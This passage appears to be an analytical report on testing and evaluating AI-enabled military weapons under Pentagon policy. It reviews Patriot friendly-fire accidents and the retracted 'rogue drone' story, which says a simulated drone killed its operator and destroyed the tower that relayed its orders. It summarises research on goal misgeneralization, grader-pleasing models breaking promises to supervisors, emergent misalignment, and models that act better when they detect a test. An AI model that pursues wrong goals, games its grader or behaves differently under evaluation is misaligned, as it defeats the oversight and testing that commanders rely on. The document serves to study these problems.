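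Live trials come next, first during development and then under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense wants operational testers to record how often a system performs unintended tasks as well as how often it succeeds at intended ones, which is the right approach for the aircraft. The department's guidebook also recommends instruments that record how the software reaches its decisions. Without them, testers can't tell whether a good result in one place will carry over to another, because that depends on whether the system's decisions were "made for the right reasons".

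Such instruments might show that the aircraft's choice to attack doesn't change when the label changes from enemy to civilian. But engineers have to ask for them in the contract and find room and power for them on board. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024), an article from the Pentagon's operational test office, identifies a related difficulty: many test methods from AI research don't suit defense programs, because one organization builds the system and another tests it.

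Some of this testing has to be repeated after the software changes, and retraining needs particular scrutiny. The Department of Defense warns in its manual that the same training data can produce different models on different runs. Two runs with the same simulator and scoring could therefore leave the aircraft with different goals, even if the code were unchanged.

Monitoring continues once the weapon is in service. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), a fact sheet from CDAO, the Pentagon's chief AI office, says testing should continue after fielding because the technology is too complex to test under all operating conditions. Monitoring matters even more for a system that keeps learning in service. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. Test results describe such a machine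 only as it was when tested, and it could acquire a wrong goal after passing every test with the right one.

### The state transition matrix

For changes to software, the directive has a more formal method. Testers identify the system's operating states and use what the Department of Defense calls a "state transition matrix", which shows how the system can move between those states. In its simplest form, this is a table of permitted moves. The aircraft's matrix might look like this:

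| Current state | To search | To track | To attack | To abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | – | Yes | No | Yes |
| Track | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Attack | No | No | – | Yes |

The table makes some dangerous changes easy to spot. If an update let the aircraft go from search to attack without first tracking the target, a "no" in the top row would become a "yes". The director of operational test and evaluation could then order new operational tests of the whole aircraft. The director can also order separate tests of new or revised states.

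This works well for software whose modes engineers wrote by hand. But an aircraft with the wrong goal goes through the same modes as one with the intended goal, so if retraining replaced the intended goal with the wrong one, the tables from before and after retraining would be identical.

The directive defines an operating state broadly enough to include the internal activity of a neural network, but including it would make the matrix useless for a different reason. The matrix would need a row for every possible state, and even a very small network with 1,000 internal units, each either on or off, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 302 digits. Real units usually take many values, so almost every moment of flight would count as a new state that might need tests.

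Engineers could take a better, intermediate approach by splitting "attack" into "attack a target labeled enemy" and "attack a target labeled civilian", and putting a "no" in every cell that leads to the second. Testers could then search the flight records for any move that the matrix forbids. The directive's definitions allow this approach but don't suggest it. It also requires software that labels targets.

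### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the aircraft completes a series of trials without attacking anything it shouldn't. If the true chance of a wrongful attack in each trial is p, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before such a clean record became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. The limit is where

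(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The last column of the table below is for a trigger (a condition that sets off the bad behavior) that occurs in one trial in a thousand. The chance that n trials include it at least once is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the trials included the trigger |
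|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 1% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 | Nearly 100% |

Three hundred live flights would be an expensive test program, and they would still leave a 74% chance that the trigger never came up. If the trigger always causes a wrongful attack, the true failure rate is 0.1%, or about one wrongful attack in every 1,000 missions. That is well within the 1% bound, but the directive doesn't settle whether it is an "acceptable level".

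Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean flights, or more than eight years at ten flights a day. Simulators can produce 30,000 trials much faster, but the resulting bound applies only to behavior in the simulator. CNAS proposes making live testing more efficient by adapting range safety rules to uncrewed systems, whose failures put fewer lives at risk. That could help testers go from 30 flights to 300, but probably not to 30,000.

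A larger problem is that the bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. Let q be the share of missions in which the aircraft meets a civilian transmitter, and f the chance that it attacks one when it does. The rate of wrongful attacks from this cause is then

q × f.

On a range with only enemy transmitters, q is zero, so the rate is zero whatever f is. The aircraft could fly 30,000 clean trials there and meet its bound of 1 in 10,000. If one mission in five along the real coast involves a civilian transmitter, and the aircraft always attacks it, the rate is 0.2 × 1, or 20%, which is 2,000 times the bound. The statistics are correct, but trials on that range provide no information about f, however many the aircraft flies.

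Testers can learn about f with fewer trials by putting a civilian transmitter in front of the aircraft and seeing what it does. If the aircraft always attacks, one trial is enough. Such a trial doesn't show how often the problem will arise in service, because the testers chose the condition instead of drawing it at random. Estimating a failure rate is a different task from looking for a fault, but a large number of clean trials can make it look as though testers have done both.

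The Department of Defense's AI guidebook tells testers to assess average and worst-case performance separately, possibly with different methods. Testers conventionally try a range of conditions and assume that performance changes smoothly between them. An artillery shell that is accurate at 10 and 20 kilometers, for example, will probably be accurate at 15. That assumption often fails for trained systems, so the usual methods tend to make them look more predictable than they are. For worst cases, the department recommends adversarial searches, in which a program uses the result of each simulated trial to choose a harder one.

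It also recommends formal methods, which can sometimes prove mathematically that a certain kind of failure can't happen. Such a proof is hard for a large network but may be feasible for a short hand-written rule that blocks attacks on anything labeled civilian. The proof would cover every condition that the rule's mathematical model describes, including conditions nobody tested in flight.

### Can trials catch a goal by its effects?

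A tester might reasonably say that none of this requires a theory of goals. A wrong goal matters because it makes a weapon do the wrong thing, and operational tests exist to find such weapons. The tester doesn't need to know whether a bad chip, a bad map or a bad score caused a strike on a harbor radar. If the trials resemble a real coast, where one mission in five involves a civilian transmitter, the chance that at least one of 20 trials will involve one is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or almost 99%.

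The guidance supports this view, since it calls for realistic conditions, unfamiliar test data and a count of unintended tasks. Crude wrong goals are also easy to catch, because they affect behavior whenever the opportunity arises. The argument is strong for a weapon with one job and a limited set of things it might hit.

Test evidence weakens as triggers become rarer, even when the tests are realistic. If a trigger appears in one in a thousand missions along a coast, a faithful copy of that coast will produce it in about one in a thousand trials. The Department of Defense makes a similar point about training data. When a system must perform well in very rare events, data that represent typical conditions "will not be sufficient and may be counterproductive". Testers need to include more unusual cases than real missions would produce, and to choose them they need some idea of what goals the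 system might have acquired. The guidebook also quotes the Pentagon's chief AI office as saying that it can be difficult, "if not impossible", to work out which conditions will cause failures.

Trials can also reveal a wrongful attack without revealing why it happened. If the engineers assume the aircraft misidentified a civilian radar and correct only the signal library, a repeat trial will show that the fix failed. But if they retrain the aircraft with a penalty for attacking that model of radar, it may learn to avoid only that model. It would then pass the repeat trial but still attack every other model of civilian radar on the coast.

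Evaluation awareness would undermine the argument more thoroughly, because every calculation above assumes that the system behaves the same way in a trial as on a mission under the same conditions. A large general-purpose model might be able to tell a trial from a mission, but a small network that hunts radars probably couldn't, except by accident, for example if every target on the range transmits on a schedule.

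Such models are hard to test even without that complication. Testers can list most of what a radar-hunting aircraft might wrongly hit, but they have no comparable list of errors for an AI agent that plans operations, writes code and sends messages. The Department of Defense notes that people often use generative AI for purposes quite different from those it was trained for, so testers may have to find out which other tasks it can do reliably, as well as how it performs the intended one. The department describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy", and the operational test manual doesn't yet apply to generative AI.

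## What accidents with automated weapons show

The two best-documented unintended engagements by an automated American weapon happened within two weeks of each other during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Both involved the Patriot, an Army air defense system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them with software and shoots some of them down. A person must approve each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an Army psychologist who has worked on air defense systems for more than 35 years, warned colleagues in 1992 to be careful with the automatic mode.

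### The British Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF), got no reply and fired. The missile killed both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

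The British inquiry found that many things had gone wrong together, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because engineers had written them to cover types from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery also couldn't check a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because it didn't have the codes loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew knew little about what else was in the air.

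The crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. The inquiry thought they had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The US military's investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

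The crew deliberately fired at the object on their screen, but they meant to hit a missile, so this was an unintended engagement in the directive's sense. Of the four causes of a wrong attack, an unforeseen interaction with the environment fits best, because the software correctly applied its criteria to a friendly aircraft that happened to fly like a missile. But the IFF reply also malfunctioned, and a working one would have prevented the shot.

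The directive didn't exist yet, but several of its clauses would have applied. It requires realistic trials, as well as training that helps operators understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had covered generic threats and neglected false alarms. The directive couldn't have fixed the Tornado's IFF equipment, which wasn't part of the weapon.

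### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, commanders had Patriot units put their launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Commanders apparently wanted a second check before each shot.

On April 2, according to Hawley, the system reported a ballistic missile that wasn't there. Investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or forgot, so the first available launcher fired. The Patriot destroyed a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

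The official account differs on whether the track was a real object and whether anyone meant to fire. US Central Command found that two batteries and a command center had all mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each report made the others seem more credible, and the command center then ordered the launch of two missiles.

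Theodore Postol, a missile defense expert at MIT, offered an explanation that could reconcile them on the first point. In MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), he suggests that batteries close together picked up each other's radar signals, creating false targets that the system then matched to real aircraft nearby. According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), it is still unclear why the missile went after the F/A-18.

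In Hawley's account, operator error is the closest description of the cause, though the design made the error easy. The same order could mean "prepare" or "fire", depending on a mode that someone had set earlier. The directive now requires interfaces to show clearly "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform", which is what the director needed to know. In Central Command's account, the main problem was misidentification, and the directive's clauses on realistic testing matter more.

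An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews in both shootings had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided against any discipline.

### A known fault

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a "substantial success" in Iraq because it had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. But the board also found three shortfalls behind the shootings. The IFF system performed very poorly, air defense units shared too little information, and the Patriot operated largely automatically, which made sense for heavy missile attacks but not for a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board recommended giving operators more control.

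Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18% that Army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, and the board estimated that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe them. If there were two million such chances, the Patriot made a fatal mistake in only one per million, yet those mistakes killed three people in two weeks. By the 3/n bound for tests with no failures, testers would need around three million failure-free trials to establish a rate that low.

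Hawley reports that a series of operational tests had shown before the shootings that the Patriot misclassified aircraft. Developers never fully fixed the problem, and crews didn't learn about it in training. The Defense Science Board was also "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the IFF system after it performed badly in many exercises. There were also anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, the kind of near miss that the incident repository proposed in Congress would collect.

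The tests had found the fault and the Army didn't act on it, so better test methods would not have been enough. The Army rewrote the software after 2003, but Hawley's team still saw friendly-fire shootings and the conditions that lead to them far too often in a 2006 trial of the new version. In 2016, Scharre wrote that the Army had since corrected the problems.

### The South African gun

On October 12, 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 others during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla. Eight guns stood in a row, 20 meters apart. The one on the far right jammed, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed, the gun swung left and fired a burst along the line, according to the defense minister's statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007).

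Early coverage suggested a computer fault. Engadget's *Software glitch investigated as possible cause of deadly robot cannon incident* (2007) reported the gun had been under fully automatic control. But Lekota said the crews had set the guns to manual that day, which meant the crews aimed the barrels at the target and clamped them in place.

A board of inquiry concluded in January 2008 that a mechanical part used to turn the gun had broken (Semono 2008, *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. The same kind of pin had failed in another country, but the manufacturer hadn't told South Africa.

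*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that the board and the police ruled out both software and negligence. Richard Young, a defense technology executive, disagreed about negligence. He said the crew seemed not to have fitted the end-stops that keep the gun from turning too far, which he considered a standard precaution.

The accident was therefore a malfunction, possibly made worse by operator error. It is more relevant to maintenance than to killer robots, though it often appears in discussions of them. If an American gun had failed this way, the relevant rules would have been the directive's requirements for hardware verification and safety design, but only if the gun counted as an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, which a gun aimed by hand does not.

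### Newer systems

The uncrewed boats the US Navy has been testing are closer to the systems the department wants to buy. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled during a test off California the month before, and another hit it and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, an uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water, but rescuers got him out. A person familiar with the accidents told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both, including communication problems between the boats' own systems and outside software.

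On that account, both accidents are best described as malfunctions, with some operator error. Neither boat attacked anything, so the governable principle is more relevant than the rules against unintended engagements. The collision also shows that shutdown is not always safe, because a stopped boat can still be in the path of a moving one.

The public details are too limited to rule out a learned goal completely. Investigators would need to know which parts of the software were trained and what the software was directing the boats to do just before the accidents. But nothing in the report suggests that either boat was pursuing a goal of its own, and a learned goal is an unlikely reason for a boat to stall.

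People still make the same mistake as the Patriot crews when no trained software is involved. On December 22, 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The Navy blamed too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, according to Janes. Under the directive, the main remedy for this kind of error would again be operator training.

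### Scharre's case that accidents are inevitable

In his 2016 report, Scharre argued that autonomous weapons will have accidents that no test program can foresee. He took the idea from sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". A complex system has too many possible interactions for anyone to map in advance. If it is also tightly coupled, so one failure quickly sets off the next, people don't have time to step in. Such accidents may be rare, but given enough use they will happen, and nobody can accurately estimate how often.

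The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a second valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. Each fault was minor, and engineers could have prevented any of them if they had anticipated it.

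Scharre argues that a human operator provides slack in a weapon system. Without one, a weapon that starts to fail can keep going until it runs out of ammunition. Every copy may also fail in the same way, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. He illustrates this risk with four weapons that attack radars, two of them hypothetical drones, which could all use the same seeker and software.

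| Weapon | Time in the air | If the software mistakes civilian radars for enemy ones |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a missile fired at a known or likely radar | About 4.5 minutes | It can hit one wrong object close to the intended target |
| Harpy, which searches a wide area | More than 2.5 hours | It can hit one wrong radar anywhere in that area |
| Drone whose operator approves each strike | Many hours | The operator can refuse, or stop after the first mistake |
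| Drone that picks its own targets | 8 to 24 hours | It can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles |

The comparison holds whatever the cause. A drone that has learned to silence every transmitter would also do the most damage under the conditions in the last row, and an operator who had to approve each strike could refuse to attack a radar that the drone had labeled civilian. Scharre's argument for keeping a person involved therefore applies to emergent goals too, although he didn't have them in mind.

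Scharre's claim that accidents are inevitable is harder to support with the Patriot shootings. He presents both as normal accidents, and the F/A-18 case fits fairly well, since interference, an ambiguous order and a forgotten mode combined within moments. The Tornado case fits less well, because Scharre says the IFF failure and the crew's excessive trust in the software were preventable, and Hawley's test reports suggest the misclassification was too.

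*Machine Failing* (2024), a journal article on how the way militaries buy and develop software contributes to accidents, argues that normal accident theory is too narrow when scholars apply it to weapons that depend heavily on software. It makes the same complaint about a rival theory, which explains why some organizations, such as the US Navy with its aircraft carriers and submarines, run dangerous technology safely for years. That record is consistent with Scharre's claim, which is only that accidents will happen eventually, but it shows that a well-run organization can go a long time without one.

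Unlike a normal accident, an emergent goal doesn't require several small faults to coincide. A single network can have such a goal even if it works perfectly. Emergent goals also needn't be rare. Slowing the system down would give people more time to notice the goal but wouldn't change it.

Scharre's 2016 report is mostly about programmed machines. He writes that autonomous systems "will do precisely what they are programmed to do". The causes of failure he gives include hacking, software errors and surprises in the environment, but not training. He mentions artificial general intelligence only in a footnote, where he says it might pose more serious problems.

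### Why this record can't settle the question

The accidents help explain why the directive focuses on malfunctions and on errors in how people and machines interact. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 version, and he uses the Patriot as his main military example of a normal accident. The directive requires clear interfaces, realistic tests and operators who understand a weapon's limits, which match the problems investigators found after 2003. There is no public record of the drafters working through the Patriot reports clause by clause, but the shootings very likely influenced them.

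The same accidents are poor evidence about goals a system acquires in training. Engineers wrote the Patriot's classification criteria by hand, so the British inquiry could find them too broad and call for tighter ones. In both shootings, the people and software were working to stop enemy missiles but had the wrong information. Better information would have saved both aircraft, just as it would have saved the trawler, but it would not have saved the harbor radar.

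Nobody trained the Patriot or the South African gun, so neither could have acquired a goal in training. The fact that none of these investigations found a learned goal therefore does not show that such goals are rare.

### The "rogue drone" that never flew

One widely repeated story does describe an emergent goal in a military drone. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air-defense missile sites. A human operator sometimes ordered it not to attack. According to Hamilton, the drone killed the operator because those orders kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send the orders.

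The Royal Aeronautical Society, which hosted the conference, published the story in its summary of the event, and news organizations around the world reported it. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never run it and wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible.

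The story is therefore not evidence that any drone, real or simulated, has behaved this way. There was no training run, and the storyteller chose what the drone did. The reasoning behind the story still has some value despite Hamilton's correction. If a score rewards only destroyed missile sites, and an operator can block attacks on them, a drone that gets rid of the operator can score higher. Pentagon test guidance warns about the same kind of badly chosen score.

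But training won't necessarily find a higher-scoring strategy. The simulator would have to let the drone destroy the operator and the tower, and it would have to end the veto once either was gone. The drone would also have to make such an attack by chance often enough during training to learn that it raised its score. An engineer who built all of that into a simulator would probably notice the problem before the drone learned the strategy.

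## What experiments on trained AI systems show

Researchers have trained real systems that skillfully pursued the wrong goal, though no drone ever did what Hamilton described. The first clear examples were systems that played simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguished two ways a trained system can fail in a new setting. It might lose its skill and do nothing sensible, or keep its skill and use it for something its designers didn't want. They call the second failure goal misgeneralization, which is one way a system can acquire an emergent goal.

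### Game players that kept their skill

In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to play from the images on the screen. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was at the far right of every training level, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same score, just as "destroy enemy radars" and "silence every transmitter" did for the radar-hunting aircraft.

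The researchers then put the coin in random places. The network still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

A success rate alone would have made this hard to see. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study, repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels. Its network got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. A player can run into the coin by accident on its way to the exit, and the network's small advantage might come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava. Without the baseline, the network's success rate means little and could be mistaken for partial success, yet Pentagon guidance offers testers no other generic measure for reinforcement learning.

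Langosco and colleagues found similar behavior in other games. In one, the network controlled a mouse in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. In another maze, the network learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The score gave it no way to learn whether color or shape mattered, because every target in training was a yellow diagonal line.

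A third game rewarded the player for opening chests, each of which used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the network still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it tried to collect the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen.

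The score was correct in all of these games, so a tester who looked only for reward hacking would have found nothing wrong.

### What the games mean for "failure"

Langosco and colleagues draw almost the same line as the directive's definition of failure, between losing a function and not performing as intended, but they also propose a way to tell which side a system is on. They compare two explanations of the path τ that it took: that it was aiming at something, or that it was following fixed habits. A system has misgeneralized its goal if it scores badly in the new setting and, on average,

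P(τ, if it has an aim) > P(τ, if it has only habits).

In a test in a small grid world, one simulated player went straight to where the target had been in training, and the calculation gave a 99.99% chance that it had a goal. Another had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point changed, and the calculation gave about a 7% chance that it had a goal. The first player is like the aircraft that hunts every transmitter, and the second is like a machine that has lost a function.

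The Pentagon couldn't use this calculation on a weapon, because it requires a list of possible aims and a probability for each, and the researchers say it quickly becomes unworkable in large systems. But it shows that engineers can precisely define "competently pursuing the wrong goal" using only what the system does, without claiming that the machine has thoughts or desires.

The researchers also examined the two parts of their CoinRun software, a critic that estimated how well the game was going and an actor that chose the moves. The critic gave its highest ratings to positions at the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference. When the researchers made the wall passable, the player went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases, so the two parts had learned different goals, both of them wrong. An auditor who studied only the critic might have concluded that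 the system's goal was to reach the wall. The directive requires staff to be able to audit and understand a weapon's technology, and this result suggests that auditing one component can give a misleading answer about what the whole system will do.

### A little variety can go a long way

Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the CoinRun network's performance by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another team varied the coin's position only within the rightmost fifth of each level, and the network then found coins anywhere. If the aircraft's training worked the same way, a few civilian transmitters in the simulator might have been enough to teach it the right goal.

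In the maze, it took more variety to change the behavior. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on the corner until that region was quite large. So it is hard to say in advance how much variety is enough. Engineers also have to know what to vary, and the team that built the aircraft's simulator never thought of civilian radars.

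*CoinRun* describes another approach, in which an agent kept learning in the new levels without any information about rewards there. That agent went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck. The approach might suit a weapon that has to adapt to a new coast, but the weapon's earlier test results would then describe an older version of its software.

### Models that work for the grader

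The governable principle requires AI to fulfill its "intended functions". A language model can appear to do so while mainly acting to satisfy the process that scores its work.

Companies that train language models by reinforcement learning often use an automated grader, which might, for example, run tests on a program that the model wrote. As long as the grader rewards helpful work, a model that tries to help its user will behave the same way as a model that tries to get a high score from the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies AI misbehavior.

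The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained one on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers in which the grader liked one style of code and users liked the opposite style. They trained the other copy on documents with the preferences reversed. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that the grader liked according to its training documents, the model was following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

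The documents had to describe the grader and another party as wanting different things, because in early trials, models that learned what one party wanted tended to act as if the others wanted it too. Following the grader then looked the same as serving the users. To check the improved method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

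They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor it would be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
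|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The change is even clearer in odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For the early version, the belief that the grader wanted the task finished roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise: (0.40/0.60) ÷ (0.24/0.76) ≈ 2.1. For the late version, it multiplied them by about 68. On average across 14 sets of programming tasks, the models also increasingly sided with the grader, while their preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

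Suppose the Air Force trained a planning agent in simulated battles, with a grader that awarded points for destroyed enemy vehicles and deducted points for hiding doubts about a target. The agent might report every doubt throughout its tests, but if it later came to believe that only destroyed vehicles affected its score, it might stop reporting them. In that case, it would never quite have been performing its intended function of giving the commander an honest picture, because it had reported its doubts only to avoid losing points.

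The study has important limits. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so they are not the model OpenAI's customers used. The researchers also implanted false beliefs, and they say their results hold only for the kinds of tasks they tested. The invented documents made both versions break fewer promises than before, perhaps because the documents mentioned honesty so often. Comparing the two beliefs is therefore more informative than either percentage alone.

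The result may not hold for other models either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained with a grader ends up this way.

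### Why such habits might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and his co-authors predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple example shows why this might happen. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice runs. If there are ten kinds of task, it has 1,000 runs to learn the proper way to do each one, but if there are 1,000 kinds, it has only ten. The habit of working out what the grader checks can earn points in all 10,000 runs, however many kinds of task there are.

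This complicates the lesson from CoinRun, where varying the training levels fixed the problem. Moving the coin worked because "go right" then stopped earning points. But if the same grader scores every run and usually agrees with the commander, no amount of variety will separate "do what the commander wants" from "do what the grader rewards". Højmark and colleagues expect this to make reward-seeking hard to remove. Adding civilian transmitters to the simulator might correct a small network that steers one aircraft, but it wouldn't reveal whether a language model in charge of many aircraft was following its commander or the scoring program.

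### Repairs that change more than they should

The directive calls for quick reprogramming, which for a weapon that uses a trained AI model usually means more training on new data. Experiments with language models suggest that this retraining can have unintended effects on behavior unrelated to the original problem.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues retrained language models on examples of code with security holes. The models then gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views, which had nothing to do with programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which reviews this work, it differs from an ordinary loss of safety training because the models can still refuse directly harmful requests. If Pentagon testers checked a retrained model's safety features only by counting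 how often it refused harmful requests, a model like this could pass.

Later researchers got similar results in several companies' models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports instead of computer code. Sometimes a very small change to the model, called a "rank-1" update, was enough. A neural network stores most of its numbers in large tables, and a rank-1 update changes a whole table by adding the product of one column and one row of new numbers. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, it takes 8,192 new numbers to alter nearly 17 million old ones.

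When officials decide whether a retrained weapon needs a new senior review, judging by the size of the update could lead them to exempt a small update that changes the model's behavior almost everywhere.

The damage is also hard to locate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe it as broad but uneven, so a retrained model may answer some questions well and others badly. None of the training schedules they tried taught the narrow task equally well with clearly less damage. However, they found that activity inside the model before retraining could help predict which answers would get worse. If that holds up, testers could use it to decide what to test first. Other researchers are working on ways to retrain a model while keeping the rest of its behavior close to the original.

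The new data in these experiments consisted of bad advice or faulty work, while engineers who fix a weapon would normally train it on examples of correct behavior, so the results don't show that every repair is dangerous. Broad misbehavior also isn't necessarily an emergent goal, since a model can give harmful answers to many questions without pursuing any consistent aim. But the results are a reason to repeat the full set of tests after retraining, including those that seem unrelated to the repair. This testing takes time, which conflicts with the clause's purpose of making repairs fast.

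### Systems that recognize a test

Trials are a good guide to how a system will perform on missions only if it behaves the same way in both, and some language models now often detect that they may be in a test.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested the AI company Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of the runs, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation. This figure comes from *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account by the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

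A model can consider that it may be in a test without believing it or acting differently because of it. Anthropic's audit comes closer to measuring whether models act differently. It used tools that read a model's internal activity and found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from the company's published report on the model and complains that the report barely estimates what the awareness did. The audit doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse in those cases, or by how much.

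One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start of the instructions saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how AI agents behave. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

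We can use these numbers to see what such a model would do to a test record. Suppose a military planning agent breaks its rules on 34% of missions but in only 7% of the trials that it recognizes as tests, and that it recognizes 96% of them. Testers would then measure

0.96 × 7% + 0.04 × 34% ≈ 8%,

or about a quarter of the true rate. The figures come from different models, and the 96% counts suspicions rather than firm beliefs, so this is an illustration and not an estimate. But it shows why more trials wouldn't help. They would give a more precise measurement of the 8%, and the statistical bounds that testers calculate from clean records would be wrong for the same reason.

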